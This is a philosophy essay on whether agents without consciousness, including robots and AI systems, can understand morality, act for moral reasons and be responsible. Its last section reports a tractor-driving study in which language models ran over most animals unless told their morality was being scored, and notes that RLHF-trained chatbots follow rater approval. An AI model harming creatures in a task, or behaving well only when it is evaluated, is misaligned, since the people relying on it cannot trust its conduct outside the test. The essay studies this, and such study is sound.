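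Both sides can find support in Sliwa's account. Semler argues that if there are several ways to reach moral understanding, a nonconscious agent can do without one of them. Sliwa does say that people with impaired emotional responses may compensate by getting better at moral reasoning, but these people still have some emotional responses. Sliwa also suggests that some of what makes an act wrong may be accessible only to people with the right experience. For example, someone who has never been through anything similar may not fully appreciate the isolation of a person whose partner abuses them. Semler grants that the robot's grasp of such things might be incomplete, but applies the sufficiency premise here too, replying that its understanding could still be good enough for moral agency.

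Another of Sliwa's suggestions helps explain why it is so hard to agree about what is good enough. On Sliwa's view, Eleanor differs from Mary only in knowing less about why eating meat is wrong. Someone understands why an act is wrong if they know enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on whom we are comparing them with. Sliwa compares this to the word "empty". We can truly call a drawer empty if the other drawers are full of junk, but not if we are comparing it with a vacuum chamber. Similarly, we can say that the robot understands why domestic abuse is wrong if we are comparing the robot with a toddler, but perhaps not if we are comparing it with a survivor.

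If that is right, to settle the dispute we have to ask which comparison is appropriate when deciding whether someone is responsible, rather than whether the robot "really" understands. Comparison with a survivor doesn't seem appropriate, because a man who beats his wife can't excuse himself by pointing out that nobody has ever beaten him. He knows enough to be responsible, although part of what he knows may come from having been hurt in other ways.

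Sliwa raises a different problem for the robot, which must learn much of what it knows about pain from other people. To get moral knowledge from advisers, you must be able to tell good advisers from bad ones, which takes some ability to recognise kindness, honesty and good sense. Without that ability, you would trust the right person only by luck. Sliwa concludes that being told things can extend the moral understanding you already have but can't create it "out of thin air".

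The robot therefore needs something to start from. It could begin with questions where it hardly matters whom it asks. Almost everyone who has felt severe pain says that it is awful, so the robot can learn this without being a good judge of character. It could also check whether people's ordinary factual claims are accurate, and whether they tell others the same things they tell the robot. Once it had a few moral beliefs, it could start to reason about who gives good advice on harder questions, such as when to break a promise in order to help a stranger.

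### Sadness, refugees and octopuses

If a small amount of experience is enough for moral understanding, people must somehow use the feelings they have had to understand very different ones. Semler calls this extrapolation and doubts that it explains how we understand other people.

Mel has been sad but never depressed. Her sadness doesn't tell her what depression is like, and a depressed person could reasonably object if she claimed that it did. Semler argues that if Mel does understand what a depressed person is going through, it isn't because she has extrapolated from her own sadness. People who have never had to flee their homes can understand that it matters morally whether someone is a refugee. A man can understand the moral significance of what women experience at work, and Semler adds that denying this would make it too easy for him to excuse his failures to understand. We also know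 that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, and why, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

The example of Mel doesn't refute Véliz, because it shows only that having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and Véliz claims that some such experience is necessary. Suppose a friend tells Mel that depression is like being sad about nothing in particular and too tired to cry. Mel couldn't have learned this from her own sadness, but she may understand it only because she has been sad and tired.

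Véliz can say, as with grief, that people who have never been refugees can draw on other experiences, such as fear and homesickness. Semler acknowledges that everyone in the examples has felt something. If people do extrapolate, that also explains why no particular experience seems necessary, since one person can draw on memories of fear and another on memories of loneliness.

The octopus is a better example for Semler. Its body and nervous system are so unlike ours that we can't work out what its suffering is like from memories of our own. At most, our own experience gives us the general idea of a state that feels awful to the creature in it. The robot would have this general idea too, but would have learned it from what people say.

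A woman who sees colours and knows that bees see ultraviolet light can't imagine what it looks like to them, but she has seen other colours and knows roughly what sort of thing she is missing. A woman blind from birth can also know that bees see ultraviolet, but she has seen no colours to compare it with. Their understanding differs, but both can use the same list of flowers to plant a garden for bees. Similarly, people may have a better idea than the robot does of what an octopus's suffering is, but it isn't clear that they need it to know that they shouldn't boil an octopus alive.

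### What victims know

Semler finds further support in Lidal Dror's *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2023). According to feminist standpoint theory, members of oppressed groups are better placed than others to know about their own oppression. Dror agrees that they often know more, because they tend to have more of the relevant experiences and more reason to pay attention, but argues that other people could in principle learn nearly all of it.

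Dror's example is Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows all the facts about the oppression of Black people in the United States, including the moral facts. Jane doesn't know what it feels like to be a Black woman facing racism, but Dror thinks she can still understand how racism works as well as someone who does.

Semler applies this to agents that have never felt anything, which goes well beyond Dror's example. Jane has presumably been insulted and left out before, so when she learns that racism hurt someone, she knows what sort of thing happened to them. Dror's argument suggests that she doesn't need to know exactly how it felt, but it doesn't show that she could do without any idea of what it is to be hurt.

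Dror also wants to prevent people who aren't oppressed from using their ignorance as an excuse. This is a good reason not to exaggerate how hard it is for them to learn about oppression. But it gives us no reason to think the robot can learn about it, and if the robot couldn't, it would have an excuse.

*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025), a reply to Dror, gives a more exact account of what experience adds. It discusses Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent scientist there repeatedly molested her, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She developed back and neck pain, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left her job. Vanello argues that part of the wrong done to Wood continued after the assaults, as she had to come to terms with being someone to whom this had happened, which was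 painful in itself. People who have had to do this can understand that part of the wrong in a way that others can't.

Vanello rejects the objection that this is knowledge about Wood's feelings and not about what the scientist did, arguing that the two can't be neatly separated. People who are angry about a remark take it to be offensive, and they can defend their anger by pointing to the words that made it so. Similarly, to explain why she felt as she did, Wood would have had to describe what the scientist had done and what was wrong with it.

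Vanello also criticises Dror's claim that what really matters is whether, and perhaps how much, someone was hurt. If victims could tell us only this, they would be like smoke alarms, which signal that something is wrong but not what it is. The robot could make this mistake if it recorded only how upset people were. To learn from Wood, it would have to ask her what had upset her and listen to the answer.

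But it could do that, and Vanello's account of where moral concepts come from suggests that it could learn a great deal. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she said that she had left her job for personal reasons. She did not know how to describe what had happened because there was not yet an established concept of sexual harassment. On Vanello's account, which draws on work by Miranda Fricker and others, people create such a concept by comparing their experiences and working out what they have in common. Once the concept exists, anyone can acquire it. Someone who has never been harassed can see a man rubbing himself against a woman on a bus, recognise what he is doing and explain why it is wrong.

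People may have to feel something to create certain moral concepts, but it doesn't follow that they have to feel it to possess those concepts. The special understanding that Vanello describes also can't be necessary for moral agency, since most people lack it for most wrongs. People who have never been harassed still have a duty not to harass anyone. Vanello adds that they have a responsibility to learn about such wrongs from those who have suffered them, which would make little sense if they couldn't learn enough that way.

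### Who has to prove what?

Semler asks anyone who thinks moral understanding requires some minimum of experience to explain two things. The first is why knowledge that doesn't depend on feeling, such as the robot's knowledge that pain is bad, is not enough for understanding wrongness. The second is why a slight acquaintance with something unpleasant would help an agent understand so much of morality.

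The second question has a fairly good answer. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which we try out an action by imagining how it would feel to the people it affects. One experience can be useful in many such trials. Sliwa quotes David Lewis's remark that once you have tasted Vegemite, you can remember, imagine and recognise the taste. A few remembered pains might similarly help you imagine many others.

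Having felt pain helps less with understanding wrongs that nobody feels. If you read a friend's diary and she never finds out, or if you vote twice in a large election, there is no pain to imagine, so you have to think about privacy and fairness to see why these acts are wrong. But Véliz doesn't need to show that feeling helps us understand every wrong. An agent that understood why voting twice is wrong, but not why torturing people is wrong, would still understand too little about morality.

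The other demand is harder to meet. An opponent could say that the robot wouldn't understand how *much* pain matters. Véliz says that for a machine that feels nothing, values would at most be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. It might rank torture far above lateness simply because its designers had done so. But Semler's robot is supposed to be able to explain the ranking, apply it to new cases and notice when a weight is wrong. It still wouldn't know what torture feels like, but Véliz doesn't show, as the argument requires, that this would prevent it from understanding why torture ranks so high.

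Semler places the burden of proof on those who think moral agency requires consciousness, and supports this by imagining a zombie that has harmed someone. The zombie knows that what it did was wrong, explains why, and offers to compensate the victim, but it doesn't share the victim's feelings. Semler asks why this lack of shared feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. The question is fair, because anyone who adds a requirement for moral agency should be able to justify it.

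But Semler is also defending a claim, that something with no feelings could understand right and wrong, and it isn't enough to say that we can't see why not. For centuries, alchemists saw no reason why they couldn't turn lead into gold in a furnace. Véliz can point out that everything we know of that understands right and wrong has feelings. This is only weak evidence that feelings are necessary, because there are few such beings and they also share features, such as having a liver, that moral understanding presumably doesn't require.

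I therefore think the burden of proof falls both on philosophers who assume that moral agents must be conscious and on anyone who says that a nonconscious moral agent is possible. In practice, it also matters what the claim is used for. Véliz worries that if we wrongly treat machines as moral agents, the people who design and sell them will escape blame for the harm the machines cause. A manufacturer that blames its robot for an injury should have to show that the robot understood what it was doing.

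## Is knowing one's obligations enough for moral agency?

Besides knowing its obligations, a moral agent must be able to act on what it knows, do so for moral reasons, and be responsible for the result. Even if the manufacturer can show that its robot knew it shouldn't hurt people, knew why, and could tell that the man it had knocked over was in pain, the robot could still have left him on the floor. Patrick, similarly, knows that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but can't be bothered to do it.

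### Caring without feeling

Véliz thinks the robot couldn't act for moral reasons at all, because beings that don't feel can't value anything, and beings that don't value anything can't act for moral reasons. Véliz calls this view Humean, after David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man can believe that his kettle is boiling dry and stay in his chair if he doesn't care about the kettle. For Véliz, caring involves feeling. A zombie feels nothing, so on this view it can't feel that it approves of its goals, and they aren't really its own.

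Semler agrees that action needs desire as well as belief, but defines desires by what they do, so the robot can want good things for other people without feeling anything. For example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and wanting it need not feel like anything. Her underlying desire to share what she knows may not feel like anything in particular either. Semler suggests that the robot might even have more altruistic desires than selfish ones, since it gets no pleasure from getting its own way.

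Hume gives Véliz less support than the label suggests. He thought some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. But he said they produce little emotion, rather than none.

Defining desire by what it does makes desires too easy to have. A robotic vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but nobody thinks it values electricity. Véliz makes a similar complaint about the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who predicted that advanced AI systems would develop "basic drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. The word "drive" suggests an urge, when the system may only have found an efficient way to do what its designers built it to do.

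So Semler needs an account of valuing that excludes the vacuum cleaner. It could start from the difference between craving something and valuing it. A smoker who is trying to quit would take a pill that removed her desire for cigarettes, but she would refuse one that removed her concern for her daughter. A robot that valued people's welfare would likewise give up other goals for it, defend it in an argument, and object to a software update that removed this value. Véliz could reply that the smoker refuses the second pill because of how she feels about her daughter. That may be true of her, but it doesn't show that valuing requires feeling.

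Véliz also quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without the ability to feel, one would be unable to care, and all options would be "on an equal footing". The neurologist Antonio Damasio described something like this in a patient with damage to the front of his brain, who spent almost half an hour weighing up two dates for an appointment, then cheerfully accepted the one Damasio picked. But this patient had lost part of the system that humans use to rank their options. A machine that ranked them in another way wouldn't have his problem. A chess computer, for example, can rank saving its queen above saving a pawn.

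The pleasure-based theory of desire would still exclude the robot. It holds that wanting something involves enjoying it or the prospect of it. Semler objects that if pleasure is caused by getting what we want, it must be distinct from wanting it. This doesn't refute the theory, because a defender can say that to want something is to be *disposed* to enjoy it, much as a fragile glass is disposed to break. The robot has no such disposition, so on this version of the theory it wants nothing.

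Semler's other reply draws on Kant, who held that following the moral law shouldn't depend on desires or feelings. Kant imagined a philanthropist so overcome by his own sorrows that other people's troubles no longer move him, but who still helps them because it is his duty. The robot would always act this way, helping people out of duty without being moved by their troubles.

Semler cannot easily rely on Kant, though, because Kant thought that the moral law moves human beings through respect, a feeling that he said reason itself produces. He also wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. Semler needs the reading of some Kantians, who say that recognising one's duty motivates a person and that respect is a by-product.

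The claim that moral motivation requires consciousness is compatible with the widespread rejection of psychological egoism, here the view that people do everything for their own pleasure, though Semler also argues that the two conflict. A father who hears his son scream runs towards the noise in terror. A feeling moves him, but he isn't running in order to feel better.

The reply about desire is the stronger of the two because it requires only that something in the robot do what caring does in us. It doesn't prove that an agent without feelings could have something that does this as well as caring does. But Véliz claims that no possible agent without feelings could, and the evidence for that claim comes from humans.

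### The right thing for the right reason

A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because the police are watching does the right thing, but he deserves no credit for it. In a definition that Véliz quotes, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that people are praiseworthy for doing the right thing if they act for the very reasons that make it right. Giving correct change is right because the money belongs to the customer, but the shopkeeper does it because of the police.

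Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck has grown up believing that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it and protects Jim instead, still thinking that this is wrong. As Semler reports, Arpaly holds that Huck is responding to what makes his act right, even though he couldn't say what it is. If so, a person can act well without knowing his obligations. In the thesis, Semler accepts that Huck responds to moral reasons but denies that he is praiseworthy, because Huck doesn't yet understand morality well enough. This standard is stricter than Arpaly's, and it suits the robot, which is good at explanations and has no feelings to guide it when its beliefs are wrong.

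Arpaly's definition raises a different problem for the robot. Semler describes a nonconscious agent that believes helping a stranger is morally right, wants to do what is morally right, and therefore helps. But helping is presumably right because the stranger needs it, and an agent moved only by the thought "this is right" seems not to be responding to that need. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem*, called such a motive a fetish, because good people care directly about things like their friends' welfare.

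Semler can avoid this by appealing to the robot's other desire, that people be well off. Suppose the robot believes that it is hurting the woman whose foot it is standing on, wants her not to be hurt, and so steps back. Its reason now seems to be the right one. An opponent will say that the robot still has only a third-personal idea of hurting. Perhaps it is following a rule, such as "avoid the state that people call pain", and does not grasp what is bad about that state.

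The hotel receptionist who was born without a sense of smell shows how to tell these motives apart. Suppose a guest arrives with one of the durians bred to have almost no odour. If she cares only about the rule, she will send him away. If she keeps durians out because they smell bad, she will ask the other guests whether they can smell it, and she may let him keep it if they can't. Her question would show that she is concerned about the smell, even though she has never smelled anything.

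In the same way, we could ask what the robot does when the rule and the pain don't coincide. Suppose patients say a new procedure is agonising, and no rule mentions it. If the robot objects because of what they say, and stops objecting when they have a good anaesthetic, then it is acting because the procedure hurts. It thinks of the pain by description, as the receptionist thinks of the smell. Whether this satisfies Arpaly depends on how we read "identical". It does if the robot only has to respond to the same fact that makes the act wrong. If the robot must also grasp that fact as a person in pain does, it fails, but so does someone who stops boiling octopuses because it hurts them.

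### A wrongdoer who feels no remorse

Semler's case of a zombie that has harmed someone tests whether such an agent could be responsible. Suppose it was reading a text message while driving and knocked a man off his bicycle. It tells him that it knew this was dangerous and that the message could have waited, and it offers to pay for the bicycle and his treatment. It doesn't know what his broken collarbone feels like, and it feels no guilt.

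Many philosophers ground responsibility in the ability to respond to reasons. Semler takes this to mean that an agent can notice what matters morally, count it for or against an action, and change course accordingly. The zombie could do all of this. It saw the cyclist, knew his safety was a reason to put the phone down, and would have done so if it had given that reason its proper weight. On this theory, its failure was an ordinary one, and its lack of feeling does not excuse it.

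Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, describes a very similar wrongdoer but draws the opposite conclusion. In the example, you blame a woman for something she did. She says that she understands your anger, sees that she should have acted differently, and will do better, but that she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since you could have just told her why the act was unacceptable. If she had done something truly evil, Bernáth thinks you would stay angry and want her to feel worse.

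An argument about blame supports this. Being morally responsible means being someone others could, in principle, appropriately blame or praise. Blame is a mild punishment, or goes with a readiness to punish, and it aims to make the wrongdoer feel guilt or shame. A being that can't suffer can't be punished, so it can't be responsible. Himma argues similarly in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that censure makes sense only for beings that can experience states such as shame. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would only imitate punishment, because losing one's freedom punishes only someone who values freedom.

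The woman's lack of feeling may show that blaming her is useless without showing that she isn't responsible. Imagine a treasurer who steals from a charity while taking medication that dulls his emotions. He admits everything, pays the money back and feels nothing. His victims may find this maddening, but few would conclude that he wasn't to blame. Bernáth can point out that the treasurer could feel guilty if he stopped taking the medication, whereas the zombie never could. Still, the treasurer's responsibility seems to depend on what he knew and did when he took the money, so Bernáth needs to explain why an unused capacity for guilt matters so much.

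It is also unclear whether punishment has to be felt. If the zombie wants to drive, taking away its licence frustrates that desire. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal scheme for holding AI agents liable, similarly argues that penalties can work on agents that don't feel fear or pain, because those agents pursue goals that penalties can thwart. This is a good reason to think that penalties could change what such agents do, but it doesn't yet show that the agents would deserve them, since people also train puppies with rewards.

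Other theories, including Shoemaker's, give emotion a central role. Peter Strawson, in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", started from the feelings people have towards those who treat them well or badly, such as gratitude and resentment. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you resent him only for the contempt. For Strawson, holding people responsible largely consists in being open to such feelings. Semler concedes that people who hold such theories won't accept the argument and may even take it as a reason to favour their own views.

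The concession may be larger than necessary. In Strawson's example, you resent the man's attitude towards you, and his not caring whether he hurts you seems to matter more than what he feels. If a zombie can want people to be well off, it can presumably also fail to want this, and the cyclist could resent it for putting a text message above his safety. Véliz would deny that something without feelings can show either good or ill will, so the argument returns to whether caring must be felt. A Strawsonian could also object that responsibility requires being able to feel guilty in return, which a zombie can't do.

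### Responsibility because it is useful

Bernáth's main target is a different defence of responsibility without consciousness, which he calls the Extension Argument and reconstructs from the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. It has four premises:

1. Highly developed unconscious agents and humans don't differ in any underlying way that is relevant to responsibility.
2. If so, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the consequences of doing so.
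3. Holding unconscious agents responsible could turn out to have good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.

The first premise rests on science. Hage argues that physical events have only physical causes, so conscious experience as such makes no difference to what anyone does. The second and fourth premises rest on ethical judgements. Bernáth finds this combination unstable because the argument uses science to dismiss the widespread conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility, then relies on ethical convictions that are more disputed. Someone could reply that ethical convictions are generally trustworthy unless science refutes them. But that reply requires very strong science, and Bernáth notes that philosophers still seriously defend the view that experiences affect behaviour.

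The fourth premise is the least plausible. When we ask whether the driver was responsible for the accident, we ask what he knew and whether he could have stopped, not whether blaming him will do any good.

These criticisms mostly don't apply to Semler, who doesn't claim that consciousness has no effects and who bases responsibility on the agent's capacities, not on the benefits of blame. But the argument about punishment does apply to Semler's zombie. So does Bernáth's further argument that an unconscious caring robot might follow the rules of good care without understanding why they are good, which is in effect Véliz's objection about moral understanding.

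### Doing wrong without being to blame

Someone who is unsure whether the zombie is responsible can still think that it acted wrongly. Semler's distinction between deontic and responsible moral agents allows this position. Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment, is an example of an agent who can do wrong but not deserve blame. He kills animals, and later a woman, without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but Semler doesn't think he is responsible.

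One objection is that Lennie is simply responsible to a small degree. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but whether an agent's acts can be right or wrong does not. Another objection is that we call children's acts wrong only to teach them. But we also call acts wrong when they are done by a child we will never meet or by adults who will never learn.

Véliz holds that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent without judging it to be responsible. Semler points out that we separate agency from responsibility all the time. If Kanav steals a colleague's dog because someone has threatened him, he has done something wrong but may not be to blame. However, Kanav is normally responsible for what he does, so his case doesn't show that an agent who is *never* responsible could do wrong. Children and Lennie are better evidence for that claim.

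Semler argues that even deontic agents need moral concepts, because it would be unfair to hold an agent to standards it can't understand. Partial possession of the concept of pain helps the robot's case most here. Lennie has felt pain but understands very little about when it is wrong to cause it, while the robot has never felt pain but can say exactly when and why causing it is wrong. If Lennie grasps these concepts well enough for his acts to be wrong, it is hard to see why the robot doesn't grasp them well enough for its acts to be wrong too.

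To be responsible as well, the robot must understand moral reasons and respond to them, and Véliz and Bernáth claim that both require feeling. A reader who agrees with them about that but disagrees about concepts could conclude that the robot can do wrong but can't be blamed for it.

Under this compromise, a robot could do wrong without being responsible, and nobody else might be fully to blame either. Semler says that if a giraffe could take money from a bank, it wouldn't have stolen anything, and we could blame whoever put it in charge of security. But if adults put a child in charge of welfare payments and she shares them out unfairly, she does something wrong. The adults are to blame for appointing her, but nobody is fully to blame for the unfair payments. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The robot would open the same gap each time it treated someone unjustly, which would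 make Véliz's worry that manufacturers will escape blame more pressing.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, between free will and moral responsibility. It defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. Great apes plausibly have that capacity without being morally responsible for anything, and the same might be true of a machine.

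### Decisions that should stay with people

Even if the robot were fully responsible, it might be the wrong agent for some jobs. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues against Indifference, the view that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a nonconscious one as the decision-maker. The robots in this argument are as competent as people and act for moral reasons.

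In the thesis version, Semler compares a mechanic with a military commander. Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to let her jump the queue because she has to get home to her sick cat. She needs someone to consider her request fairly, and a robot could do that. Eleanor is a soldier whose commander must decide whether to send her on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks it matters that the commander can share in the unit's trust and fellow feeling, and can feel the weight of the decision afterwards.

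These verdicts rest on two differences between these robots and people. The robots don't feel emotions, so they can't return anyone's affection or regret. Semler also assumes that only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake, which means a robot can wrong us but we can't wrong it. So a robot shouldn't sit on a jury. A defendant should be judged by equal members of the community who could one day be on trial themselves. Doctors fall in between. A robot might be fine for a single screening, but a patient who needs years of treatment may want a doctor who can care about her.

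Being responsible is different from being held responsible. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a corporation can have something that works like guilt. It can believe that it was at fault, focus on its failures, compensate people and change its ways. Semler agrees that this makes the corporation responsible. But when people hold a company responsible for an oil spill, they also want someone to feel terrible about it, and the company can't feel that.

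A Strawsonian will think this concedes the point. If holding someone responsible properly includes wanting them to feel bad, then an agent that can't feel bad seems less than fully responsible. Semler can reply that the cyclist may be entitled to an apology from the zombie even if he would find one from a human more satisfying.

Semler says that, given the assumption about moral status, we would be permitted to punish artificial moral agents for things they hadn't done, if that were useful. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the robot is a genuine moral agent who could correctly explain that the accusation was false. The assumption is also disputed. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who think that beings without consciousness could have welfare or moral standing, and argues that systems with no experience of any kind could in principle count as persons in John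 Rawls's political sense. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, side with Semler. They think consciousness is necessary for moral status, but that a limited form of moral agency might be possible without it.

### Verdicts on existing systems

None of this implies that any machine is already a moral agent. Semler concluded in a January 2025 thesis that existing systems were not moral agents, using as main examples chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, then built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Part of Semler's argument was that these systems answered inconsistently when users reworded a question, lost what they had learned in a conversation once it ended, and did nothing until someone typed a prompt. These criticisms apply more to chatbots of that period than to an agent that works through a long task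 by itself.

Another argument in the thesis has held up better. Developers trained ChatGPT partly by having people rank its answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that ranked highly. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, it would have given sexist answers. Semler concludes that when ChatGPT gave decent answers, it acted at best in accordance with moral reasons, not for them. Its training alone can't settle this, since children also learn from approval, and a child raised by thieves may learn to steal. We need to know what the system does when approval and the moral reason conflict.

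More recent writers have mostly reached the same conclusion. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't morally responsible because reasons don't guide what they say and they don't own it as a commitment. Keshet seems right that picking words partly at random isn't choosing. Keshet also says that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully describe how the models work. That is less persuasive, because a complete description of a person's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the models' failures as evidence against crediting them with robust moral competence. For example, they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one.

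*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating the moral reason from the instruction. Nine language models each drove two simulated tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or go round it, which usually took 2 extra units of fuel from a tank of 208. One briefing did not mention morality, while the other told the models that their team would also be scored on whether they behaved as a moral agent would, without explaining what that meant.

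Five of the six models that reasoned before answering killed fewer than 6% of the animals when given the moral briefing, but all six killed more than 84% without it. The pig in the road was the same in both versions, so a model that swerved for the pig's sake should have swerved in both. The models also steered around nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues take as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals.

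Even the moral briefing became less effective when the researchers added four lines about how the tractor works. The share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

The models may have taken the briefing that didn't mention morality to mean that they were playing a game in which the animals didn't count. But it told them to act as though the shift were real, and most farmhands would steer round a pig without being reminded of morality. The results suggest that these models were mostly responding to what the briefing asked of them. They don't show that the models would have done better if they had felt pain. A robot that felt nothing would still go round the pig under either briefing if it reliably wanted animals to be unhurt. Having felt pain doesn't guarantee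 that concern, since a man who had broken several bones might still run over an opossum to get home sooner.
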